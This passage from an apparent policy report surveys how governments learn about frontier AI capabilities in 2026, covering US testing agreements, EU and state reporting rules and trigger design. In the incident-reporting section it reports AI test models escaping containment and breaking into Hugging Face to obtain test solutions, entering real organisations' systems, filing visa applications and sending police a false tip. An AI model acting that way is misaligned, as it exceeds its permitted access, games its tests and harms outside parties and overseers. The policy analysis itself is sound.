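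The missing records of failed attacks are especially important. Ten successful attacks could come from 20 attempts or from 10,000. If there were 20 attempts, a model that made every one succeed would only double the number of successful attacks. If there were 10,000, a model that raised the success rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent would increase the number from 10 to 100. A register of successful attacks alone does not show which case applies, and without records of what stopped the failed attempts, nobody can tell which defences are working.

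Records of biological attacks are even less informative. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36, or about 0.02 per cent, used a biological weapon. Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, so they are a poor basis for estimating the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000.

Investigators of an incident need to establish whether AI made a difference. A chat log can show that an attacker asked a model for help, but not whether the attack would have failed without it. Investigators would also need to know what the attacker could already do, which steps the model helped with, and whether the same help was easy to find elsewhere. The developer may hold the chat log while the victim knows the damage and an insurer knows the cost, so someone has to combine their records. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer,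 the developer has no log.

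## How governments find out what models can do

Nearly everything a government learns about a new model is at first known only to the developer. Officials can learn it when the developer lets them test the model, when a law requires the developer to report it, or when the evidence becomes public. These channels differ in how early officials get the information and how easily a company can withhold it.

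### From a training run to an official's desk

Before a large training run, a developer knows how much compute it plans to use and may have a forecast of the model's loss. During the run, engineers test saved versions of the model, and staff may use one in their own work long before customers do. Developers usually run their most thorough tests in the weeks before release. After release, a company that hosts its own model can see what people use it for and some of what goes wrong.

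| Stage | What the developer knows | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and training | Compute budget, forecasts from small models | The European Commission, once the developer knows the model will pass the EU's compute threshold |
| Internal use | Scores of saved versions, how staff use them | California, in periodic summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Release | Full test results, remaining risks | The public, under California law; the Commission, if the developer has signed the EU's code of practice |
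| After release | Misuse, accidents, better ways to run the model | The Commission and California, after serious incidents; New York from January 2027 |

The US federal government and Britain are missing from the last column because neither Congress nor Parliament has passed a law requiring such reports. Both governments rely mainly on companies' consent.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

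The American testing centre is part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

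In May 2026, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the department said it had renegotiated the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let government scientists test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The details then disappeared from the department's website, and Reuters could not find out why, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

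President Trump added a second procedure on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, explain how it is meant to work:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets it, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
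3. The developer may give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
4. The first release goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

The order expressly creates no licence or permit. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days instead of 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

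Thirty days is long enough for many tests, such as SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, but not for a trial with human volunteers like Active Site's, in which the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. The order's tests also cover only cyber abilities. A model that was ordinary at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not meet the threshold, and officials would have to learn of the danger through the centre's separate agreements or from the developer.

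The order gave agencies 60 days to write a framework with the practical rules, such as how the government would protect a company's secrets, and they met the deadline in early August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials took companies through the document at a meeting but did not let them scan or photograph it. One source said its definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not published the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

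### Whether companies can refuse

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that developers cannot in practice decline to take part, although participation is formally voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited release, which it widened only after the administration had agreed.

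The Cato Institute, whose politics are very different, also calls the result a licensing system in disguise. It considers the informal version worse than a formal one because a company has no clear decision to trace or dispute. An analysis in Just Security points out that the order invokes no existing statute, so courts would quickly block any attempt to make it a compulsory permit.

These positions are compatible. A company that would win in court may still prefer to cooperate, because its model could stop being competitive before the case ends. Levi and colleagues add that a developer that refuses could find it harder to win government contracts.

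This kind of pressure makes a company unlikely to refuse a government's request for information outright. But it doesn't establish which facts the company should disclose, so a developer can answer every question officials ask and still leave out a result they didn't think to ask about.

### A small centre that moved closer to the White House

The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story (ABC News, November 2026). Two trials a year like Active Site's, at $1.9 million each, would use 38 per cent of the centre's budget.

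It also lacks a permanent leader. The department hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

The centre used to publish some of its findings, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has since stopped, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the halt to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who cited national security.

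Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

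Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Defenders reply that a small centre close to the president may gain influence and money. Both effects are plausible, and no available evidence shows that anyone has changed a result. But under EO 14409, the NSA's director consults Cairncross and Kratsios when deciding which models are covered. If the centre's staff also answer to them, the centre would struggle to check those decisions independently.

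### The case for and against secrecy

Some secrecy improves testing because it keeps test answers out of models' training data. Hostile governments could also learn from published tasks which weaknesses the NSA knows how to find. And companies may share more about an unreleased model if they trust officials to keep the information from competitors.

These reasons apply less well to the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In that remark, the official claimed discretion over what to publish but did not identify any harm that publication would cause.

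Companies outside the process are at some disadvantage. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that can see the rules. Critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

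Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. For example, if the NSA gave models too few tokens during testing, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and nobody outside the agency would know.

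Congress can learn some of this in private. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the two companies each gave a classified briefing to the staff of a House committee in April 2026. Such briefings allow some oversight without helping attackers, but legislators hear the developer's account of its own model, and without the centre's reports they have less to compare it with.

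Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its test questions private but still publishes scores, methods and error ranges. AISI's reports on cyber abilities also give the number of tokens each model could use, so readers can judge how far the results may understate a danger. A similar approach would suit the American programme, which could keep its test items secret and publish its procedure and a summary of the results. Officials could withhold a finding until defenders had fixed the weakness it exposed.

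### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act gives officials some information earlier than any American law does. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

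These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories normally send the Commission a report on each model by the time they release it. The report includes their evaluation results and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

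The code also calls for forecasts from developers, who have the best data. Each signatory defines risk tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do, and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

The Commission can also combine estimates in a way that no single company can. Suppose that four developers each see a 30 per cent chance of reaching the next tier for cyber attacks within six months. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets there is

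$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 = 0.76$$

If all four are waiting for the same technical advance, the probability could be as low as 30 per cent. The Commission therefore needs the developers' reasons as well as their numbers.

Several things could make the forecasts less useful. Companies define their own tiers, so "the next tier" may mean different abilities at different companies. A developer that predicts an early date invites scrutiny, so it has a reason to be vague or choose a later date. Outsiders may be unable to check the record, because the code requires developers to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where that helps reduce risk. The Commission could still score the forecasts privately, as organisers of forecasting tournaments do, and learn which companies to trust.

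### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish their safety procedures and, when they release a new or substantially modified model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

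| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Passing the compute threshold | Two weeks | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
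| California SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | No |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reports that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that Kratsios was briefed. But Axios reports that state laws do not cover what happened. California's law, for example, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury,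 although it also counts some deceptive behaviour by a model. The federal framework had no process for public incident reports.

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also does not make the company discover it sooner. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*.

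A similar delay occurred in the autumn. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website, one in May and the rest in August. Anthropic discovered a group of incidents in late September and told the State Department about the applications on 8 October. A 72-hour rule would have shortened the delay of about five months by only days. Requiring companies to search their logs regularly would have shortened it more.

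The White House responded that disclosure was "not optional" and that companies must report incidents immediately. Less than two weeks earlier, on 29 September, it had announced an accord with the industry, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. The October statement changed the tone of that policy, but Curi and colleagues note that it did not specify any penalty for companies that failed to report.

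Federal policy may also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to identify state AI laws for possible legal challenge. Morrison Foerster (2025) point out that the order singles out laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. The order cannot overturn a state law by itself, since that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. One proposed replacement for the state laws is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill for federal oversight of frontier AI whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

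### Britain's voluntary access

AISI has no legal power to enter a company or demand a model. Developers give it access by agreement, sometimes before release. In 2024 the government announced plans to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament had passed no such law by December 2026.

AISI still receives more than many regulators do, partly because developers can use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. It also shares results with national security agencies and foreign partners, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The government presents publication as a way to build trust and inform debate. Because AISI tests models from competing companies with the same methods, it can make comparisons that no single developer can.

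But this access depends on decisions outside Britain. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, government agencies, banks and companies in allied countries lost access without warning, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. AISI has since tested newer OpenAI models, so its access to American companies' models did not end. A British law could require companies that sell models in Britain to submit them for testing, but it would not help if the US government forbade them to share a model or if they chose not to sell it in Britain.

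### Models used only inside companies

Most of these arrangements are tied to a model's release. A developer can use a model internally for months, to write code or run research, without triggering a pre-release test. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the market, and purely internal use can fall outside it. California's periodic summaries are the clearest exception, but they cover only the assessments of catastrophic risk that a developer has made.

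The delay matters more when progress is fast. METR's latest figure is that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a company uses its best model internally for six months before releasing it, that model's time horizon will be about three times as long as that of the public models at the start of those six months. An official who follows only released models would underestimate what the company can already do.

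Internal models can also affect people outside the company, as the visa applications showed. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Staff who see such problems may be the only people able to report them, and SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose catastrophic dangers. Inspectors can help too, but in a voluntary inspection the company decides what they may publish, as Anthropic did with METR's study.

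### Foreign and open-weight models

A government probably can't test a foreign model before release unless the developer cooperates. The EU can impose conditions on any company that sells in its market. The American agreements cover only the companies that have signed them, and none of the five named in May is Chinese.

Once released, open-weight models are easier to examine than closed ones. Evaluators can download one, remove its safeguards and fine-tune it without asking anyone, and they can publish their results without revealing a company's secrets. CAISI's report on DeepSeek and AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models both show how useful public evidence can be. But attackers can download the model as soon as evaluators can, so testing it then gives governments no time to prepare for its release. The American framework may not cover open-weight models. Officials discussed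 open-source models with companies in August, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but PYMNTS reported that the testing programme does not cover them.

### Improvements after release

A model's abilities can grow after its developer has filed every required report. Under the EU's code, signatories should update their reports when something undermines their earlier conclusions, and generally every six months for their most capable models. California asks for a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model. Both rules work best when the developer makes the improvement itself.

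People other than a model's developer often improve what it can do, as when AISI's staff raised a model's cyber score by improving its scaffold. If a criminal group did the same, the developer might have no new model to report and no reason to repeat its tests. A company that hosts the model might notice unusual activity in its logs, but there may be no such logs for an open-weight model. Governments can learn about these improvements only by retesting old models with the newest tools, as the May 2026 agreements allow the American centre to do.

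## Deciding when to act on uncertain evidence

Even without conclusive evidence about a model, a government can compare what a precaution would cost with the harm it would probably prevent.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

In the simplest rule, a precaution is worth taking when

$$p \times s \times D > C$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the harm if nobody acts, $s$ is the share of it that the precaution would prevent, and $D$ is the loss. $C$ is the cost of the precaution, including any benefits of the model that people would give up.

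In an invented example, officials estimate a 2 per cent chance that criminals will use a certain model over the next year for a cyberattack costing $5 billion. A programme of extra defences would cost $20 million and prevent 40 per cent of the loss. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.4 × $5 billion, or $40 million, which is twice the programme's cost.

Officials seldom know $p$ this well, but they can turn the rule round and calculate the probability at which the programme breaks even:

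$$p^{*} = \frac{C}{s\,D} = \frac{\$20\text{ million}}{0.4 \times \$5\text{ billion}} = 1\%$$

The experts now only have to judge whether the chance of an attack is above 1 per cent. Two who put it at 2 and 20 per cent disagree widely about the danger but should give the same advice.

The decision is harder when estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose five experts put the chance at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 10 per cent. Their median, 0.5 per cent, is too low to justify the programme, but their mean, 2.4 per cent, is high enough. Officials who trust all five equally should use the mean, because the median would still be 0.5 per cent if the last expert had said 1 per cent instead of 10. The decision then depends on that one expert, so officials should also find out what the expert knows.

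A government that follows this rule will raise many false alarms. If it acts whenever the chance of harm is just over 1 per cent, about 99 in 100 of its precautions will guard against harm that would not have happened. Each precaution may still be sensible, just as fire insurance is sensible for a house that never burns down.

The rule is less useful for catastrophes. If the loss would be $10 trillion, a $1 billion precaution that removes a tenth of the risk breaks even at a probability of 1 in 1,000. No forecaster has a track record that could distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, and the estimate that the precaution removes a tenth of the risk may be just as speculative. The rule also treats a tiny chance of ruin as equivalent to a moderate loss that is certain, although many people would pay extra to avoid ruin.

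### What a government gains and loses by waiting

Waiting is worthwhile if it brings information soon enough. Suppose the 2 per cent in the example reflects doubt about the model, with a 20 per cent chance that it can carry out the attack. If it can, the chance of an attack during the year is 10 per cent, spread evenly over the months. If it can't, there will be no attack. A trial would settle whether the model can carry out the attack.

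| Choice | Expected loss prevented | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now and pay for the whole year | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Wait for a 6-month trial, then act only if the model is dangerous | $20 million | $4 million | $16 million |
| Wait for a 3-month trial, then act only if the model is dangerous | $30 million | $4 million | $26 million |
| Act now, pay monthly, and stop after 6 months if the trial finds no danger | $40 million | $12 million | $28 million |

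Waiting for the three-month trial is better than committing to a full year of defences, but waiting for the six-month trial is worse. Immediately starting a programme that the government can cancel is better than all three. In practice, trials are slow and imperfect, and their results can soon be out of date.

Irreversible decisions call for more caution. If a company hosts the model and withdraws it after a six-month trial shows it is dangerous, the expected loss before withdrawal is $50 million in this example. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn, so if attackers can use it for three years before defences catch up, the expected loss is $300 million. A delay that is too expensive for a hosted model may therefore be justified for an open-weight one.

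Precautions can do irreversible harm too. If a government restricts a model that would have helped to discover a drug, patients may die waiting for the drug, and lifting the restrictions later will not help them. Rules can also outlive their purpose, so a rule made on weak evidence should have an expiry or review date.

### Four kinds of trigger

Officials can't repeat this analysis for every model, so laws use triggers, which are conditions set in advance that require someone to act. The usual triggers are based on training compute, measured ability and the passage of time. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested adding a measure based on loss.

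| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large models, even before training starts | Gains from better methods, post-training or more computing per answer | Capable models need less compute and fall below the threshold |
| Loss | Gains from better pre-training methods as well as from more compute | Gains from post-training and tools | Changes in training text and tokens make scores hard to compare |
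| Capability test | A tested ability, whatever produced it | Untested abilities and ones that testers fail to draw out | Models outgrow the test, and new tools improve old models |
| Fixed dates | Improvements after release, including unexpected ones | Anything that happens between checks | Faster progress allows larger changes between checks |

Training compute is the easiest threshold to apply because a developer knows its compute budget before training begins. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California, so the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has extra duties under the EU's law but none under California's. Both thresholds become less reliable guides to a model's abilities as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. A model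 with that ability would then be far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. Cheaper chips would also push a larger number of harmless models over both thresholds.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

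$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which means its next-token predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus considers this a large advantage, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

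Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, so a perplexity limit would have missed it. Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz still wants every developer to publish its scores, because changes between a company's successive models are informative. Perplexity has the same weakness as a legal trigger that loss has always had, because nobody knows beforehand which dangerous abilities will appear at which value.

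Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger, but they require a trained model. They are also subject to all the problems of elicitation, saturation and poor test design. Checks at fixed dates are crude, but they are the only trigger in the table that would make officials re-examine an old model when nothing about it appears to have changed.

The triggers work best in combination. Governments can use compute or loss to decide which developers must test their models, the test results to decide what those developers must do, and the calendar to decide when they must test again. A model missed by the first check never reaches the tests, so the compute threshold should be low enough to include some harmless models.

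### How far below the danger level to set a trigger

Safeguards take time to build, and models keep improving in the meantime. Suppose that the trigger is at level $K_T$, the danger begins at level $K_D$, safeguards take $L$ months, and the capability doubles every $d$ months. When the safeguards are ready, the capability will have reached $K_T \times 2^{L/d}$. To keep this from exceeding the danger level, a government needs

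$$K_T \le \frac{K_D}{2^{L/d}}$$

If safeguards take six months to put in place, work on them must start at a capability level low enough to allow for six months of growth. In November 2025, AISI estimated that capability on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, work must start at the danger level divided by 1.7. A year later, METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months for mostly software tasks, which means dividing by 3.2.

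The six months do not include other delays. If evaluators test models every two months, a model may pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, and officials then need time to decide. The table shows the effect for a government that considers models dangerous once they can complete forty-hour tasks.

| Delays included | Total | Trigger if capability doubles every 8 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3.6 months |
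|---|---|---|---|
| Building safeguards | 6 months | 24 hours | 13 hours |
| Building safeguards, and time between tests | 8 months | 20 hours | 8.6 hours |
| Both of these, and one month to decide | 9 months | 18 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Passing a new law and putting it into effect | 24 months | 5 hours | 24 minutes |

The last row is the best argument for giving officials legal powers before they need them. A government that waits for a warning before drafting a law would have to treat a 24-minute time horizon as that warning, and models passed that level long ago.

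Poor elicitation calls for a further margin. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget let models complete tasks about seven times as long. A government that tested with the smaller budget might have to lower its trigger by another factor of seven, from 7.1 hours to about one hour. If a margin puts the trigger below what today's models can do, the government should start building the safeguards now instead of waiting for a test result.

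The formula also assumes steady growth. If a model jumps from below the trigger to above the danger level, the government has no time to prepare, and no reasonable margin can prevent this. For such cases, it needs defences that work without a warning.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment specifies what action to take if a trigger occurs. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users cannot easily get such help from it. People can agree on this response even if they disagree about when, or whether, a model will have this ability. If no model ever does, the commitment requires little beyond the testing.

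At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks along these lines.

Companies soon had to apply the frameworks to ambiguous results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with biological weapons. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though the company had not established that it was. Applying safeguards when the danger cannot be ruled out builds a safety margin into the commitment, but some models will get safeguards they do not need.

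Companies can drop voluntary commitments when they are no longer willing to keep them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, because it doubted that stopping alone would help while competitors continued. By the end of November, however, it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, improved. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's latest measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

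Governments have begun to write similar conditions into their own rules, including the risk tiers in the EU's code of practice and the NSA's threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposes that all AI companies limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. But the industry has agreed on a principle at most, because the proposal lacks important details. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

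### How much evidence to demand

The break-even calculation assumes that officials may act on a probability, but many people think they should first have firmer evidence that the harm is real. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They add that in debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, calls for evidence-based policy helped industries play down the problem's urgency and delay regulation.

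The historical comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes it is stalling. Scientists could also study large numbers of sick smokers, whereas nobody has data on AI-assisted epidemics. This difference supports the worry about neglected risks. Rare disasters leave almost no records compared with common, minor harms, so a government that demands the same amount of evidence for both will act mainly on the minor harms.

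Casper and colleagues want the first AI regulations to produce evidence, by making AI's risks easier to identify, study and debate. They do not conclude that governments should regulate without evidence. They list 15 goals for such policies and find that the EU and six countries, including Britain, China and the United States, could all do substantially more to meet them.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues view the term "evidence-based policy" more favourably in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want scientific understanding to guide AI policy, and policy to speed up the production of evidence. In practice, this is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend. Both groups could support testing and disclosure rules now, but they disagree over what a government should do about a serious risk while the evidence is still coming in.

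There are also good reasons to fear false alarms. A restriction can delay useful products, and repeated warnings about harms that never arrive can lead the public to ignore the next one. A government can make this less likely by stating in advance how often it expects its warnings to be wrong. It can also match the burden of a measure to the strength of the evidence. For example, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm may justify a week of testing but not a ban.

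### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

A government could try to slow the growth of capabilities instead of setting the trigger lower. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7.2 months, the margin needed for six months of preparation would fall from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 1.8.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the means to slow development if it became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,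 argues that companies and governments must prepare beforehand, or they will be unable to coordinate when the time comes. In terms of the expected-cost rule, the employees were asking governments to accept a modest cost now so that they could still choose to slow development later.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh:

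- A developer would assess a frontier model's risks before training or internal use as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both their release and further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
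- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day period, during which staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. It also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

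Fourteen days is less than SecureBio needed to test GPT-6.2 Astra. Sixty days would cover the laboratory work in a trial like Active Site's, but not recruiting volunteers or analysing the results. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow by about 9 per cent in 14 days, 46 per cent in 60 and 77 per cent in 90. The rest of the field might advance by about this much while one company waited, so a company has reason to want a rule that binds its competitors.

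David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, objects to this reasoning. In September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Anthropic's delay shows that they don't need it. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each gains by racing ahead whatever the others do. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, so voluntary delays will probably stay short.

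After the November essay, Sacks made a second charge, "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company shapes rules to keep out smaller rivals. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $10 billion and 20 per cent at one earning $50 million.

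Limiting the law to companies near the frontier would spare most small developers, including those making the custom models that Sacks mentions. It would not spare a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic, and regulatory capture would do the most damage in that case. The exemption could also leave smaller models uncovered. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially those that people can download and modify. A government could exempt small companies from paperwork but still test their most capable models at public expense.

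Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as self-interest. Companies seeking protection usually want one weak national rule and immunity from lawsuits. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and argues that obeying it should not shield companies from liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The testers could also stop Anthropic's own training runs. None of this rules out self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should police itself. This possible conflict of interest is a good reason for public officials to set the thresholds and appoint the testers, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

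Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also distinguishes a pause from pacing, which means choosing a speed that institutions can cope with. Leicht complains that nobody has worked out what pacing would involve, so opponents attack things that supporters do not want and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive.

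Political support is also uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and Congress passed no new law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Leicht still expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, perhaps after further incidents, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone designs workable rules and enforcement first.

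## Preparing for a capability that arrives without warning

No safety margin can cover a very sudden jump in ability, so governments also need defences that help regardless of what the next model can do. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, came close to being such a jump.

### How Claude Mythos Preview arrived

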